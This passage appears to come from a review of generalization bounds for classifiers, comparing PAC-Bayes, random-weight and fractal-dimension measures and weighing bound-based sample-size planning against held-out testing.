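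A popular PAC-Bayes measure was steadier but gave almost the same value for three image collections of very different difficulty. One bound, based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, ranked the collections correctly and stayed close to the actual errors. However, it ignores the training procedure, so it cannot help a user choose between procedures. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) reports that networks that started from deliberately bad weights had larger generalisation gaps, but the proposed measure of their training paths did not track those gaps.

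The weight on the penalty also matters. A fixed weight can lead to overfitting, but Zhu and colleagues show that if the weight grows faster than n, the method hardly learns at all, and its error approaches 0.5 for some populations. The constants that make a bound valid are therefore not necessarily good ones for choosing a classifier.

### Planning a study

Górriz and colleagues suggest using their bounds to choose a sample size large enough to detect a real difference, but their experiments do not test this. The required size depends heavily on the formula. For two features and 20% training error, the table gives 250 cases under Vapnik's form and 55 under compression. These are the sizes at which each bound can certify the classifier. In Górriz's simulation, 50 cases already gave nearly the lowest error, so following the bound would have meant collecting data the classifier did not need.

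The calculation also assumes that the laboratory can guess its training error in advance. A study with exactly 55 cases would miss its target if the line made 12 errors instead of 11. With a held-out test, the laboratory can allow for unexpected errors by adding test cases. If the classifier's true error is 0.20, a test on 15 cases has only a 65% chance of giving a limit below 0.5. A test on 20 cases, which allows up to 5 errors, has an 80% chance.
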